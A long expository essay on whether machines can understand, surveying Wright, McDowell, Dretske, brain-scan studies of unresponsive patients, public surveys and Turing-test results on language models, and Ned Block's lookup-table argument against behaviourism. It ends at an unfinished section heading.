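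Chihara and Fodor thought that the appeal to criteria was a form of behaviourism. Its supporters deny this, and most of them would agree that someone can itch without scratching or scratch without itching. They disagree among themselves about how secure criteria are. On Crispin Wright's view, I may reasonably say that Tom is in pain if he behaves as people in pain do and I know of nothing that counts against it. If I then learn that he is rehearsing for a play, I no longer have good reason to say so. Philosophers call such information a defeater because it removes the support that evidence gave to a belief. John McDowell objected that if Tom's behaviour leaves open whether he is in pain, it cannot give me knowledge that he is. On McDowell's view, Tom only seems to satisfy the criterion for pain when he is acting.

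Neither version settles whether a machine understands. If Wright is correct, we may credit a fluent machine with understanding until we learn something that defeats the attribution, and people disagree about whether facts about its program would do so. If McDowell is correct, the machine's fluent answers might satisfy the criterion or only seem to, and we may be unable to tell which by listening. Our ordinary use of the word "understand" is not much help either, because we learned it from dealing with people, when very few of us had talked to anything else.

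### Direct perception

Other philosophers deny that we have to infer someone's mental states from her behaviour. Max Scheler wrote in 1913 that we are directly acquainted with a person's joy in her laughter and her shame in her blushing. More recently, analytic philosophers have taken up the idea.

Fred Dretske gave an account of what it takes to see that another person is in a given mental state. On his account, I can see that Tom is angry without seeing his anger, just as I can see that a metal rod is hot without seeing the heat. This counts as knowledge only if, in the circumstances, Tom would not look angry to me unless he was. His wife may be able to see that he is angry when a stranger can't. Similarly, a teacher who has taught a child for years may see from the child's face that she has followed an explanation.

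A machine meets Dretske's condition if it would not give these answers unless it understood. Searle's opponents may believe that the machine meets it, but Searle denies this, so nobody can settle the dispute by claiming to see that the machine understands. Dretske also held that we can see what other people think and feel, but merely presuppose that they are thinking beings. Hardly anyone questions this presupposition about people, but whether it holds for a machine is a large part of what the two sides disagree about. Quassim Cassam goes further and holds that we can know by perception that another person is a thinking being. His claim rests on the view that a person's behaviour reveals her state of mind, and extending that view to a machine would also need an argument.

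### What we take for granted about each other

Psychologists have studied how people attribute mental states to others, which is a separate question from what justifies those attributions. According to one account, children develop a rough theory of other people's beliefs and desires and use it to explain what those people do. In a test that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised in 1983, children of four to six seemed able to recognise that someone else had a false belief, while three-year-olds seemed unable to. Later experiments suggested that infants may already do so at 15 months. If this account is correct, even young children infer other people's mental states from their behaviour.

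The philosophers Robert Gordon, Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman proposed instead that we simulate other people. If I want to know what you will conclude from what you already believe, I can think about the same subject and see what I conclude. In Heal's account, I make use of the fact that I have a mind too. The method is reliable only to the extent that your mind works like mine. If I used it on a machine that reached its answers in a quite different way, I might confidently but wrongly expect the machine to find the same things difficult as I do, and I could not have discovered the mistake from its earlier correct answers.

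We also assume that other people learned in roughly the way we did. A teacher who hears a right answer to a new question assumes that the pupil had some lessons, saw a few dozen examples and has forgotten many of them. Such a pupil is unlikely to have memorised the answer, so a few good answers are strong evidence that she can work them out. The teacher would need a much longer test for a pupil who might have memorised every textbook in print.

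These assumptions help explain why we ask for so little behavioural evidence. Hauser pointed out that we credit children and animals with particular mental abilities on the basis of very limited performances, which he called partial Turing tests. For example, we say that a dog wants to go out because it is behaving as dogs do when they want to go out. Hauser thought this supported crediting computers with mental abilities on similarly limited evidence. But a small sample of behaviour may be enough with a child or a dog because we already know so much about children and dogs.

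People credited their neighbours with understanding long before anyone knew what brains do, as supporters of the Other Minds Reply can point out, so the attribution does not need neuroscience. But those people didn't rely on behaviour alone, though they may have relied mainly on it. They also knew that their neighbours had been babies, had learned to talk from their parents, and ate, slept and bled as they did.

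### The pupil who can only recite

Some pupils say the right things without understanding them. Suppose a pupil recites from her textbook that a prime number is a whole number greater than 1 whose only whole-number divisors are 1 and itself. When her teacher asks whether 9 is prime, she has no idea how to begin, and he concludes that she does not understand the definition.

The teacher changed his mind because of something else she did or failed to do. He learned nothing about what went on in her head, so this example supports the view that we judge people by behaviour, provided we add that a recitation is a small part of the relevant behaviour.

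Now suppose that, before he asks about 9, her brother tells him that she learned the sentence last night as a string of sounds. He begins to doubt that she understands, although she has done nothing new. This time he is relying on how she came to produce the sentence, but that probably matters to him because it leads him to expect that she will fail when he asks about 9. If she then dealt correctly with 9, 51 and 1,001, and could explain her answers, he would decide that she understood, however she had learned the sentence.

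A cleverer pupil might memorise all 168 primes below 1,000 and could then say correctly whether any number up to 1,000 is prime. If the teacher found her list, he would expect her not to know whether 1,001, which is 7 × 11 × 13, is prime. Here too, he learns something about answers she has not yet given by finding out how she produces them.

A behaviourist can agree with the teacher in every case, because for a behaviourist understanding includes what the pupil would do as well as what she has done. These cases show that we rightly use information about how a pupil produces her answers, but they do not show that the process matters for its own sake. To show that, we would need two candidates who would answer every possible question identically but produce their answers in different ways. No real pair of pupils is like that, which is one reason philosophers use imagined machines in their examples.

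Hauser used a related example against Searle. We would not say that a tourist who depends on a Chinese phrase book understands Chinese, but he thought that we would credit her with some understanding if she memorised the book. He suggested that we might likewise credit Searle with understanding if he memorised the whole program. But a phrase book contains translations, so a tourist who has memorised it knows which Chinese sentence to use to ask the way to the station. Searle could memorise every rule in the room without learning that any of the symbols are about hamburgers. He is more like the pupil with her string of sounds, except that his answers are always appropriate.

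### Understanding without movement

Researchers have sometimes credited patients with understanding when the patients showed no outward behaviour to judge by. In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues reported on a 23-year-old woman who had been in a vegetative state for five months. Patients in this state may open their eyes but show no sign of awareness. The researchers scanned her brain using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of activity in different parts of the brain.

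Scientific American's *Is Anybody in There?* reports that Owen and his colleagues first found that a patient's brain responded to ordinary speech as the brains of healthy volunteers did. Because this response might be automatic, they then asked her to imagine playing tennis. Activity rose in her supplementary motor area, which helps plan movement. When they asked her to imagine walking through her home, activity rose in regions involved in navigation. They could not distinguish these patterns from those of healthy volunteers given the same instructions. Owen concluded that she could understand speech and follow simple instructions.

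Critics objected that the words "tennis" and "house" might have triggered the brain activity without the patient being aware. Owen's group replied in *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"* (2007) that additional data and other imaging studies ruled this out, and that awareness was still the simplest explanation. Both sides accepted that a brain's response to a word does not by itself show that someone has understood an instruction. Clinicians have kept this distinction. The review article *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* distinguishes patients who follow commands on a scan from those whose brains process language but who show no evidence of doing so consciously.

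Owen's patient was not a rare exception. Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, pooled data on 353 adults with brain injuries from six centres in several countries. Staff examined each patient at the bedside with a standard scale, without knowing the results of the brain tests. Within seven days of that examination, each patient also had a command-following test using fMRI, electroencephalography (EEG, which records electrical activity at the scalp) or both. The commands included imagining a game of tennis and imagining opening and closing a hand.

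| Result of the bedside examination | Patients | Responded to commands on fMRI or EEG |
|---|---|---|
| Coma or vegetative state | 140 | 28 (20%) |
| Some signs of awareness, but no response to commands | 101 | 32 (32%) |
| Followed commands or spoke intelligibly | 112 | 43 (38%) |

Of the 241 patients who did not respond to commands at the bedside, 60, or about one in four, responded to them on a brain test. *Can she hear me?*, a 2026 article, gives "up to 1 in 4" as the figure for patients diagnosed as vegetative, but in this study the rate for patients in a coma or vegetative state was one in five.

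More than 60 per cent of the patients who could follow commands or speak at the bedside showed no response on the brain tests (last row of the table). Bodien and colleagues think the tests may demand more than a bedside command does, since a patient has to remember the task and keep at it for minutes. They also set their methods to avoid false positives, which meant missing some patients who can respond. Failing such a test is therefore weak evidence that a patient doesn't understand.

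The positive results are also somewhat uncertain. The rate ranged from 2 to 45 per cent across centres, which used different tasks and recruited patients differently. Since the sample was not random, the overall rate may not hold for patients elsewhere. Patients who had both kinds of test were more likely to show a response on at least one (36 of 79, against 24 of the 162 who had only one), but the two kinds agreed little better than chance. Bodien and colleagues suggest that awareness may fluctuate between tests or that fMRI and EEG measure somewhat different things. These problems cast more doubt on the exact rate than on the best individual cases, where a patient produces the right pattern for each instruction over several minutes.

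If "behaviour" means what people outwardly say and do, these cases refute the claim that we credit people with understanding on the basis of behaviour alone. A defender of the claim might answer that imagining a game of tennis on request is also behaviour. But then a machine that only converses as we do has not matched all our behaviour, and we would also have to look inside it for a fair comparison.

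Outward behaviour still matters to the argument, because researchers relied on it to find out what the scans mean. Blood flow in the supplementary motor area became evidence that a patient was following the instruction to imagine playing tennis because researchers had seen the same pattern in people who could speak and move, and who could confirm that they had understood the instruction. In the studies behind the 2024 results, the centres first tried their methods on groups of 5 to 16 healthy volunteers, and between 70 and 100 per cent of them showed a response. To apply the results to a patient, the researchers also had to assume that her injured brain still works enough like a volunteer's for the same pattern to mean the same thing.

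Nobody could calibrate a scan for machines in this way unless there were already some machines that everyone agreed could understand. Researchers can examine the inside of a language model in great detail, but they have no such machines to compare it with.

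## When do people credit machines with understanding?

Psychologists have studied how people attribute mental states to machines, using surveys and having participants chat with programs posing as people. The consistency argument assumes that we judge other people's understanding by their behaviour alone and that a machine could behave as well as people do. The results bear on both premises, but only indirectly on understanding, because the researchers mostly asked about thought, intelligence or consciousness, or just asked which speaker was human.

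### Agency and experience

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, tested whether people think of mind as something a creature simply has more or less of. They used online surveys, which 2,040 people completed. Each survey covered one of 18 capacities, such as feeling pain. Respondents compared 13 characters two at a time and said which had the greater capacity. The characters included a five-month-old baby, a frog, a family dog, a man in a persistent vegetative state, God and a robot called Kismet.

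The researchers then looked for capacities on which the same characters tended to score highly, and found two groups, which they called experience and agency. Experience covers hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, consciousness and six other capacities. Agency covers self-control, morality, memory, recognising emotions, planning, communication and thought. Experience accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in the ratings and agency for 8 per cent, so a single scale would have captured most of the differences between characters. It would not have captured the unusual case of God, whom respondents credited with a lot of agency but little experience.

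The 18 capacities did not include understanding a language or a story. The closest were thought and recognising emotions, the second of which Gray and colleagues described to respondents as understanding how others are feeling. Thought had a correlation of 0.73 with agency and 0.68 with experience, and recognising emotions had correlations of 0.83 and 0.54. Both were more closely related to experience than self-control was, which had correlations of 0.97 with agency and 0.18 with experience. If people regard understanding as a kind of thinking, they may associate it with experience almost as much as with agency, and may hesitate to attribute it to a machine they believe feels nothing.

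That is partly a guess, and the evidence for it is old and limited. Only one of the 13 characters, Kismet, was a machine. Respondents saw a photograph of it and read that it perceives social signals and responds with its gaze, facial expressions and babbling. Later researchers have sometimes found three dimensions instead of two.

### A three-party Turing test

Since then, machines have become much better at conversation. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. In each game, a judge spent up to five minutes exchanging typed messages on a split screen with two "witnesses", another participant and a program. Both witnesses tried to persuade the judge that they were human, and the judge then had to say which one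 was.

The programs were three language models (GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and LLaMa-3.1-405B) and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple written rules. The researchers gave each language model written instructions, called a prompt. The basic prompt told it to convince the judge that it was human and supplied useful facts, such as recent news. A longer "persona" prompt also told it to answer like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

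Participants played 1,023 games. Because some critics think five minutes is too short, Jones and Bergen later recruited another 205 people from Prolific for 396 games of 15 minutes each. Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 for these games because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then. The table gives the share of games in which the judge took the program for the human.

| Program | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
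|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | – |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

Judges who could not tell the difference would choose the program about half the time. The judges chose ELIZA far less often than that, so they were not guessing in every game. No group chose LLaMa with the persona significantly less than half the time. The result for students, however, comes from 108 games, too few to rule out that they had a slight ability to recognise it.

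Judges chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over a real person in 73 per cent of its games overall. Reversing every verdict would have identified the machine 73 per cent of the time, so its messages must have differed from people's in some way that the judges noticed but misread. Jones and Bergen explain this by saying that judges compare each witness with their own idea of what people and AI systems are like, and a program can fit the idea of a person better than a real person does. They add that some people would presumably also beat others at seeming human, and that the human witnesses might have done as well as the model if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

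For the consistency argument, these results make it hard to deny that a machine can match people in a short typed conversation with a stranger. In the five-minute games, the median conversation was only eight messages long. Jones and Bergen suggest conversations of an hour or more, expert judges and rewards for correct verdicts, any of which might make the machines easier to detect. No typed conversation would satisfy Harnad, whose Total Turing Test also requires a machine to recognise and handle real objects.

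### What the judges asked about

Turing imagined an examiner asking about the choice of words in a sonnet, but most of Jones and Bergen's judges asked nothing like that. In 61 per cent of games they made small talk about things like the witness's job or day, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Some judges said they could "just tell", but the most common reasons they gave for their verdicts were the witness's writing style, including typos (27 per cent), and the flow of the conversation (23 per cent).

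Judges often took ignorance as a sign that a witness was human. One judge chose a witness as the human because its error made it feel more human, and reasons of this kind were among the most reliable. Some judges chose ELIZA because they did not think an AI would be so rude. A judge could therefore conclude that a witness was the machine because it seemed to understand everything she asked.

The persona prompt is further evidence that a program's win rate does not measure understanding. It raised GPT-4.5's overall rate from 36 to 73 per cent, but telling the model to sound shy and use slang can hardly have doubled its grasp of what the judges were saying. Jones and Bergen respond to a related worry, that the models won by superficial tricks. They argue that a model might lose for superficial reasons but can't win on tricks alone, since it has to seem more human than half of the real people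 it competes with. This is a good reply if the test measures how human something seems, as they are inclined to think. But we credit many people with understanding who would make a poor impression on a stranger in five minutes.

Whenever a judge chose the program as the human, she also mistook a real person for a machine, even though that person was answering her questions with ordinary human understanding.

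### What people say about ChatGPT

Unlike judges in a Turing test, survey respondents know when they are being asked about a machine. In *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, Colombatto and Fleming (2024) asked 300 adults in the United States about ChatGPT and "phenomenal consciousness", the capacity for subjective experiences such as feelings and sensations. The University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* (2024) reports their result as showing that two-thirds of people think tools like ChatGPT have some degree of consciousness. According to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, people who used such tools more often were more likely to attribute some consciousness to them. Using ChatGPT may make it seem conscious, or people who find it lifelike may use it more.

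The two-thirds figure may overstate how strongly most participants believed that ChatGPT is conscious. They rated it from 1 (clearly does not have conscious experiences) to 100 (clearly does), and the figure includes everyone who chose more than 1. A participant who chose 5 may have meant that ChatGPT is very slightly conscious, or that it almost certainly isn't conscious.

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, used the same scale in a larger survey and analysed answers from 410 American adults recruited in the summer of 2024. Of these, 43 per cent chose the lowest rating, compared with 33 per cent in the survey about a year earlier. Most still chose a higher rating, but half of all participants gave 6 or less. The rise in firm denials may not be a trend, since the later participants also did a quiz with advice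 from ChatGPT and the earlier ones did not.

The same participants rated ChatGPT for 20 other mental states. The average rating was 12 out of 100 for states related to experience, such as happiness, fear and guilt, and 59 for states related to intelligence, which included knowing, reasoning, considering and planning. Most people in this sample evidently did not think that a machine must feel something to know or reason. The list did not include understanding. People might rate ChatGPT lower for understanding than for knowing, since they sometimes say that a pupil knows a rule without understanding it.

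In the quiz, participants chose which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice, and could then change their answer. The advice actually came from people who had taken the quiz before. Participants who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent were much more likely to take the advice, while those who rated its capacity for experience higher were somewhat less likely to. The researchers drew everyone's advice from the same small pool of earlier answers, and it was right about 62 per cent of the time, roughly as often as the participants themselves. The differences in trust therefore more likely reflect what people already believed about ChatGPT than what they saw it do.

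This is some evidence against the claim that we attribute mental states based on behaviour alone, at least if "behaviour" means what a machine has done in front of us. A defender can answer that those beliefs also came from behaviour, since people had used ChatGPT or heard what it could do.

### Which features of a conversation make a difference

What a machine talks about also affects people's judgements. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes an earlier survey in which people judged how conscious a language model seemed from its dialogue. Expressions of emotion and the model's comments on its own thinking affected their judgements more than signs of knowledge did. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* gives "I might be wrong" as an example of such a comment. The survey also found that the same feature could make a model seem more conscious to one person and less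 to another.

These findings concern consciousness, and the features that matter for understanding may be different. Expressing emotion is a strange reason to credit a machine with understanding arithmetic. Admitting possible error is a better reason, at least in people, because a pupil who can tell which of her answers are doubtful usually knows more about the subject than one who can't. For a machine, it depends on whether the machine does so more often when it is more likely to be wrong.

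People can also see minds in things that show very little behaviour. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) discusses a classic film by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel in which triangles and a circle move around. Viewers described a chase, a fight and a frightened victim. Presumably few would have insisted that the shapes were really afraid. As with Searle's automatic door that "knows" when to open, people can describe something in mental terms without meaning it literally.

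*The Embodied Hijack* summarises a review of research which found that users regularly ascribe beliefs, intentions and goals to systems that they admit have none. This makes surveys about machine understanding hard to interpret. Someone who says her satnav "thinks" she is on the motorway has not necessarily taken a position on the Chinese Room. To find out, a researcher would need to ask a further question, such as whether the satnav really thinks so or whether this is just a convenient way to talk.

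### Knowing that it is a machine and knowing how it works

Many people respond to a program as they would to a person, even when they know it is a program. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, saw this in its users. Researchers now use the term "the ELIZA effect" for the tendency to read more understanding into a program than its workings justify. *The Embodied Hijack* cites evidence that people keep attributing mental states to a system after being told it is artificial.

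The ELIZA effect may wear off if the program is simple enough. According to Freire and colleagues, the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever hold that the impression of talking to someone soon disappears with ELIZA but survives with language models. The Turing test results fit this view. On Prolific, ELIZA won 27 per cent of games when judges had up to five minutes and 17 per cent when they had 15, whereas GPT-5 still won more than half of the longer games. Freire and colleagues object that better performance does not show that the attribution is correct, and could simply strengthen the ELIZA effect.

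Searle thought we would change our minds about a humanlike robot if we learned how it works, which is very different from being told that it is artificial. The participants in the 2025 survey all read the same introduction, which described ChatGPT as a chatbot built on a large language model but included almost nothing about how it arrives at its answers. The survey therefore can't show whether knowing more about a machine's workings would change people's minds about it.

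A direct test would have two groups read the same conversation and give only one of them an account of how the program produced it. The account would have to be specific, because "it looks up stored replies" and "it learned from a vast amount of text" might have opposite effects, and "it only predicts the next word" explains the program but also encourages people to think less of it. A comparison in which some participants read a conversation with a person, along with an equally detailed account of how that person had learned what to say, would also be useful. Without it, if the explanation lowered people's ratings of the machine, we could not tell whether they cared about how the answers were produced or were just less impressed by anything once it had been explained.

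### Asking the public about the Chinese Room

Searle expects his readers to agree that the man in the room understands no Chinese. Philosophers have argued for decades about what follows from the story. None of the surveys and Turing tests described above presented it to members of the public, so the results don't show whether ordinary people share Searle's intuitions.

An experimenter who used the Chinese Room story would have to word it carefully. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, the man's answers lead the people outside to "mistakenly suppose" that there is a Chinese speaker in the room. This is a fair account of Searle's view, but it would give participants the answer. Participants might also say that the man doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system does, as supporters of the Systems Reply would. A survey that asked only about the man would make Searle's argument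 look more popular than it is.

*Zombie Intuitions*, a study in experimental philosophy, examines how logically equivalent descriptions of a thought experiment lead people to different judgements. The thought experiment concerns "zombies", imagined beings that are physically just like people but have no conscious experience. If the same is true of the Chinese Room, people's reactions may depend partly on whether they read about meaningless squiggles or about fluent answers, although Searle's story contains both.

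### Can most people be wrong?

If a good survey found that 80 per cent of people think ChatGPT understands what they type, this would be evidence about how people attribute understanding, but it would not show that ChatGPT understands. Likewise, a survey in which 80 per cent of people denied that ChatGPT understands anything would not show that they were right. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (Khadangi, 2026) makes the same point about the surveys on consciousness, arguing that they are informative about how people perceive language models but not about whether the models have any experience.

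Denying that a machine understands can be a mistake that needs a psychological explanation, just as crediting it with understanding can. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) describes both the error of thinking that language models think like humans and the opposite error of thinking that they have no understanding at all. His example of the second is the AI policies of two academic publishers, which state that such programs "are unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". He objects that this treats such thinking as all or nothing. He recommends saying which tasks a system can reliably do, and not taking fluent prose as evidence of beliefs or desires.

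That is sensible advice for publishers, but it doesn't settle the disagreement with Searle. He could accept a complete list of the tasks a program can do and still deny that it understands any of them, while a functionalist given the same list and an account of the program's inner states could say that it understands a good deal. Neither can show that the public is mistaken without first saying what understanding is.

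People's habit of attributing mental states to machines could still be evidence that machines have them, if it leads to accurate predictions. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* sets out an argument of this kind. We can often predict what ChatGPT will say by treating it as a helpful assistant with beliefs and goals, and one explanation is that something in it works like human psychology. In this argument, successful predictions support the attribution even if only a few people make them. But the predictions may succeed for other reasons, such as the model being good at playing the part of an assistant.

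Surveys can also show that people are judging by something irrelevant. A judge who chose a witness because of a typo would probably not claim, on reflection, that typos are a sign of understanding. Someone who gives every machine the lowest rating just because it is a machine, without looking at anything it has said, also needs to explain why that is enough. People can hold a true belief for a poor reason, but then their agreement adds little support to it.

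People have often seen understanding where there was none and missed it where it existed. Users confided in ELIZA, and seventeenth-century scholars thought dogs were clockwork. More recently, bedside examinations missed some brain-injured patients who could follow commands. Researchers discovered this with a better test. Polling the staff who had examined the patients would only have shown how many agreed with the bedside result.

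## Does it matter how the behaviour is produced?

Brain tests revealed understanding in patients whose outward behaviour showed none, so what goes on inside someone can be evidence of understanding. A behaviourist can accept this, because the patients would presumably have answered if they had been able to move. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation, yet one could be intelligent and the other not, because they processed information differently. No behaviourist can accept this view, which Block called psychologism. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, so a system without it presumably understands nothing either.

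Real pupils can't settle this, so Block imagined a machine that would always have a sensible reply.

### The definition Block wanted to refute

Block first made behaviourism as strong as he could. If we define intelligence as passing the Turing test, whether a machine counts as intelligent depends on the judges, who may be gullible or may reject an intelligent machine because its style gives it away. So he dropped the judges and supposed, for the sake of argument, that behaviourists could say in their own terms what makes a reply sensible. He also required only the capacity to reply sensibly, since someone who is paralysed or pretending to be stupid still has it. He thus defined conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including those that nobody makes.

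Some well-known objections to behaviourism fail against this definition. Hilary Putnam imagined people who feel pain but have no tendency to show it, and we can also imagine people who perfectly fake pain they don't feel. But it is hard to see how something with no intelligence could perfectly fake intelligence, since faking it that well seems to require intelligence. Block's machine is an example of how something unintelligent could do it.

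### Building the machine

The lookup-table machine, later nicknamed Blockhead, holds a typed conversation of up to an hour. Block described how to build and run it:

1. Take every string of sentences that somebody could type in an hour. English has a finite number of words, so the number of strings is enormous but finite.
2. Keep only the strings that read as a conversation in which every second sentence is a sensible reply. A large and clever team makes the selection. To make the replies convincing, the team imagines a particular person giving them, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.
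3. Record these strings on tape.
4. When the questioner types a sentence, the machine finds all the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence.
5. When the questioner types another sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one and prints its fourth sentence. It carries on in this way until the hour is up.

Claude Shannon and John McCarthy used a giant table of conversations as an objection to the Turing test in 1956, but philosophers usually associate the idea with Ned Block.

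Block's machine only compares strings and prints them. Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it has a sensible reply to whatever anyone types and is therefore intelligent by the behaviourist's definition.

Block did not think that a body would make any difference in principle. Suppose a Martian's eyes send its brain pictures made up of black and white dots, like newspaper photographs. Only a finite number of such pictures can follow one another in a given time, so programmers could in principle list every sequence and store a suitable movement for each. If he is right, a robot that worked like this could pass even Harnad's Total Turing Test.

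### The size of the table

Suppose a conversation runs to 1,000 words, each from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are (10^4)^1000, or 10^4000, possible sequences. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. If we could store one sequence on each atom, conversations of 20 words would use every atom, because (10^4)^20 is 10^80.

Most of these sequences are gibberish, but leaving those out still leaves too many. Even if there were only two sensible choices for each word, there would be 2^1000 conversations, or about 10^301. Block also considered an estimate based on sentences, using the psychologist George Miller's figure of around 10^30 grammatical 20-word sentences. If 10^15 of those make sense, a number Block called utterly arbitrary, and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, the table would have to contain 10^1500 strings.

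Block suggested ways to store less. The team could store a branching tree with only one reply to each remark, so that only the questioner's words would vary. If the questioner types half of the 1,000 words, this cuts the number of possibilities from 10^4000 to 10^2000. Limiting the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words, would cut it to about 10^1465. He also pointed out that real people misread questions, get bored and ramble, so a machine that only had to do as well as most people might manage with a few trees and some of ELIZA's tricks. But he admitted that such measures only put off the point at which the numbers become unmanageable.

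### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible. Behaviourists were offering an account of what intelligence is, so a coherent description of something that fits the account without being intelligent refutes it. Similarly, if someone defines a forgery as a copy that experts can tell from the original, we can object that a perfect forgery would still be a forgery, even if no forger could paint one.

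This is a good reply to a definition, but a behaviourist might instead claim that it is a psychological law that anything that can converse sensibly is intelligent. Block answered that the obstacle to building his machine comes from physics. If matter were infinitely divisible, the tapes might fit inside a head, and people in such a world could have the same psychology as we do. So it can't be a law of human psychology that only intelligent things converse sensibly.

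The size of the lookup table matters when we ask whether good conversation is evidence of understanding. Someone who has long and varied conversations with a machine that fits into a building can be sure that it is not looking up stored conversations, because no building could hold enough of them. The machine must produce its replies by a method that needs less storage. They do not yet know whether that method amounts to understanding, but they have ruled out the simplest way of being fooled. The lookup-table machine is therefore a much better objection to behaviourism than to the ordinary practice of taking good conversation as evidence of understanding.

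The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed building the point about size into the definition of intelligence. To count as intelligent, a system would have to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion, in which every extra step multiplies the work. Block pointed out that this gives up behaviourism, since it sets a condition on what goes on inside the system. He also thought the condition might exclude people, because our brains may only postpone the explosion for long enough to get by.

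### Whose intelligence is it?

Another possible reply is that the intelligence belongs to the people who compiled the table. Block agreed, since if the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. But unlike someone at the other end of a two-way radio, the programmers finished their work before the first question and never hear any of the questions, so the capacity to reply belongs to the machine.

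Block thought a programmed machine could still be intelligent. If engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, it could come up with answers that nobody had put into it. Its intelligence would then be its own, just as ours is our own even though our parents did much to shape it.

A behaviourist might still say that sensible conversation always requires intelligence somewhere, though not always in the thing that produces the words. Block discussed a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves in his game against the other, so the grandmasters are really playing each other. We think he is a genius until we learn his method. More behaviour would have exposed the trick, because the man would be lost as soon as one of the grandmasters went home. Nothing similar would expose the lookup-table machine during its hour of conversation.

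Block also considered the possibility that the tapes had come into existence by a cosmic accident. There would then be no programmers and no intelligence behind the replies, yet the machine would converse exactly as before. He concluded that the machine is unintelligent because its processing is so elementary, whoever or whatever made the tapes. This answers the behaviourist who looks for intelligence elsewhere. However, nobody would believe in such an accident, and we would be right to take the conversation as evidence that somebody intelligent had been involved at some stage.

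A behaviourist can insist that the machine is intelligent. Rachlin presumably would, since he thought that finding a piece of stale cheese inside a robot should not change our minds about it. Block has no theory of intelligence to refute him with. He said that the machine lacked a certain "richness" of processing, perhaps to do with applying general principles of learning and problem solving, and wished he could say more. He compared himself to someone who, without knowing what life is, can reject a definition of it that implies paper clips are alive. But everyone agrees that paper clips are not alive, while Block's argument works only for people who share his judgement that the machine is not intelligent. Most do, including many who disagree with Searle.

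### Why this does not prove Searle right

If Block is right, good answers do not guarantee understanding. This is part of what Searle wanted to show, but functionalists already accept it. Block needs only one kind of processing that fails to produce intelligence, while Searle has to rule out every program. Searle drew this distinction himself. He claims that no formal principles are enough for understanding, not simply that machines with the same inputs and outputs can work on different formal principles.

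Block thought a being could differ from us internally and still be intelligent. He imagined that we trade with Martians, enjoy their films and publish in their journals, then discover that their minds work quite differently from ours. Perhaps we reason directly in the sentences of our language, while they first translate everything into a more logical code. He thought it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that they are not intelligent. The lookup-table machine is unintelligent because of the particular way it works, not because it works differently from us.

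Rey draws on the same distinction in his answer to Searle, the 1986 article *What's Really Going On in Searle's "Chinese Room"*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later complained that Searle treats functionalism as if it were behaviourism, which ignores everything between input and output, whereas functionalists care how the output is produced. Rey does not believe that everything that passes the Turing test thinks, or that understanding a language is like consulting a manual of conversations. He outlined what he called a modest mind, which perceives its surroundings, draws inferences, makes decisions based on its goals and its representation of the world, and translates between a natural language and its own inner representations. He thought that to explain what such a system does, we would have to attribute the same states to it as to an ordinary Chinese speaker.

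The three positions give different verdicts on two imagined machines whose Chinese is equally good:

| | Machine that looks up stored conversations | Machine that runs a program like Rey's modest mind |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviourist | Understands | Understands |
| Functionalist such as Rey | Does not understand | Could understand because of its program |
| Searle | Does not understand | Does not understand because of its program |

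Only the second machine divides Searle from the functionalists, so it matters which of the two his readers imagine in the room. Searle allows the man to follow any program, but he also says that all the man knows of Chinese is that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle", which makes the rules sound like a table of replies. A reader who pictures a table will rightly say that there is no understanding in the room, and Rey would agree. To test functionalism, she has to picture the man working through every perception, inference and decision of a modest mind by hand, which would take him an extremely long time. The man would still not understand Chinese, as Searle says, but it is much less obvious that nothing else in the room would understand it.

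Block used an example much like Searle's but drew a different conclusion. He imagined a robot double of you with a tiny person in its head who speaks only Chinese and has a manual, in Chinese, that describes your psychology. Someone asks the robot in English who its favourite philosopher is. The little person receives a description of the sound, works out from the manual that you would make the noise "Heraclitus", and makes the robot produce it. Block thought the robot simulated your thoughts without having any, although he admitted that he had not fully argued for this. Yet he held that some other systems in which little people manipulate symbols would be intelligent. He rejected this one because its inner states did not cause one another in the way that ours do, an objection that a better program might avoid.

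He also warned against relying on such intuitions. The philosopher William Lycan had suggested imagining yourself the size of a molecule inside somebody's brain. As you watched the other molecules bounce about, it might seem absurd that they had anything to do with that person's experience, even though they do.

### What we learn when we open the robot

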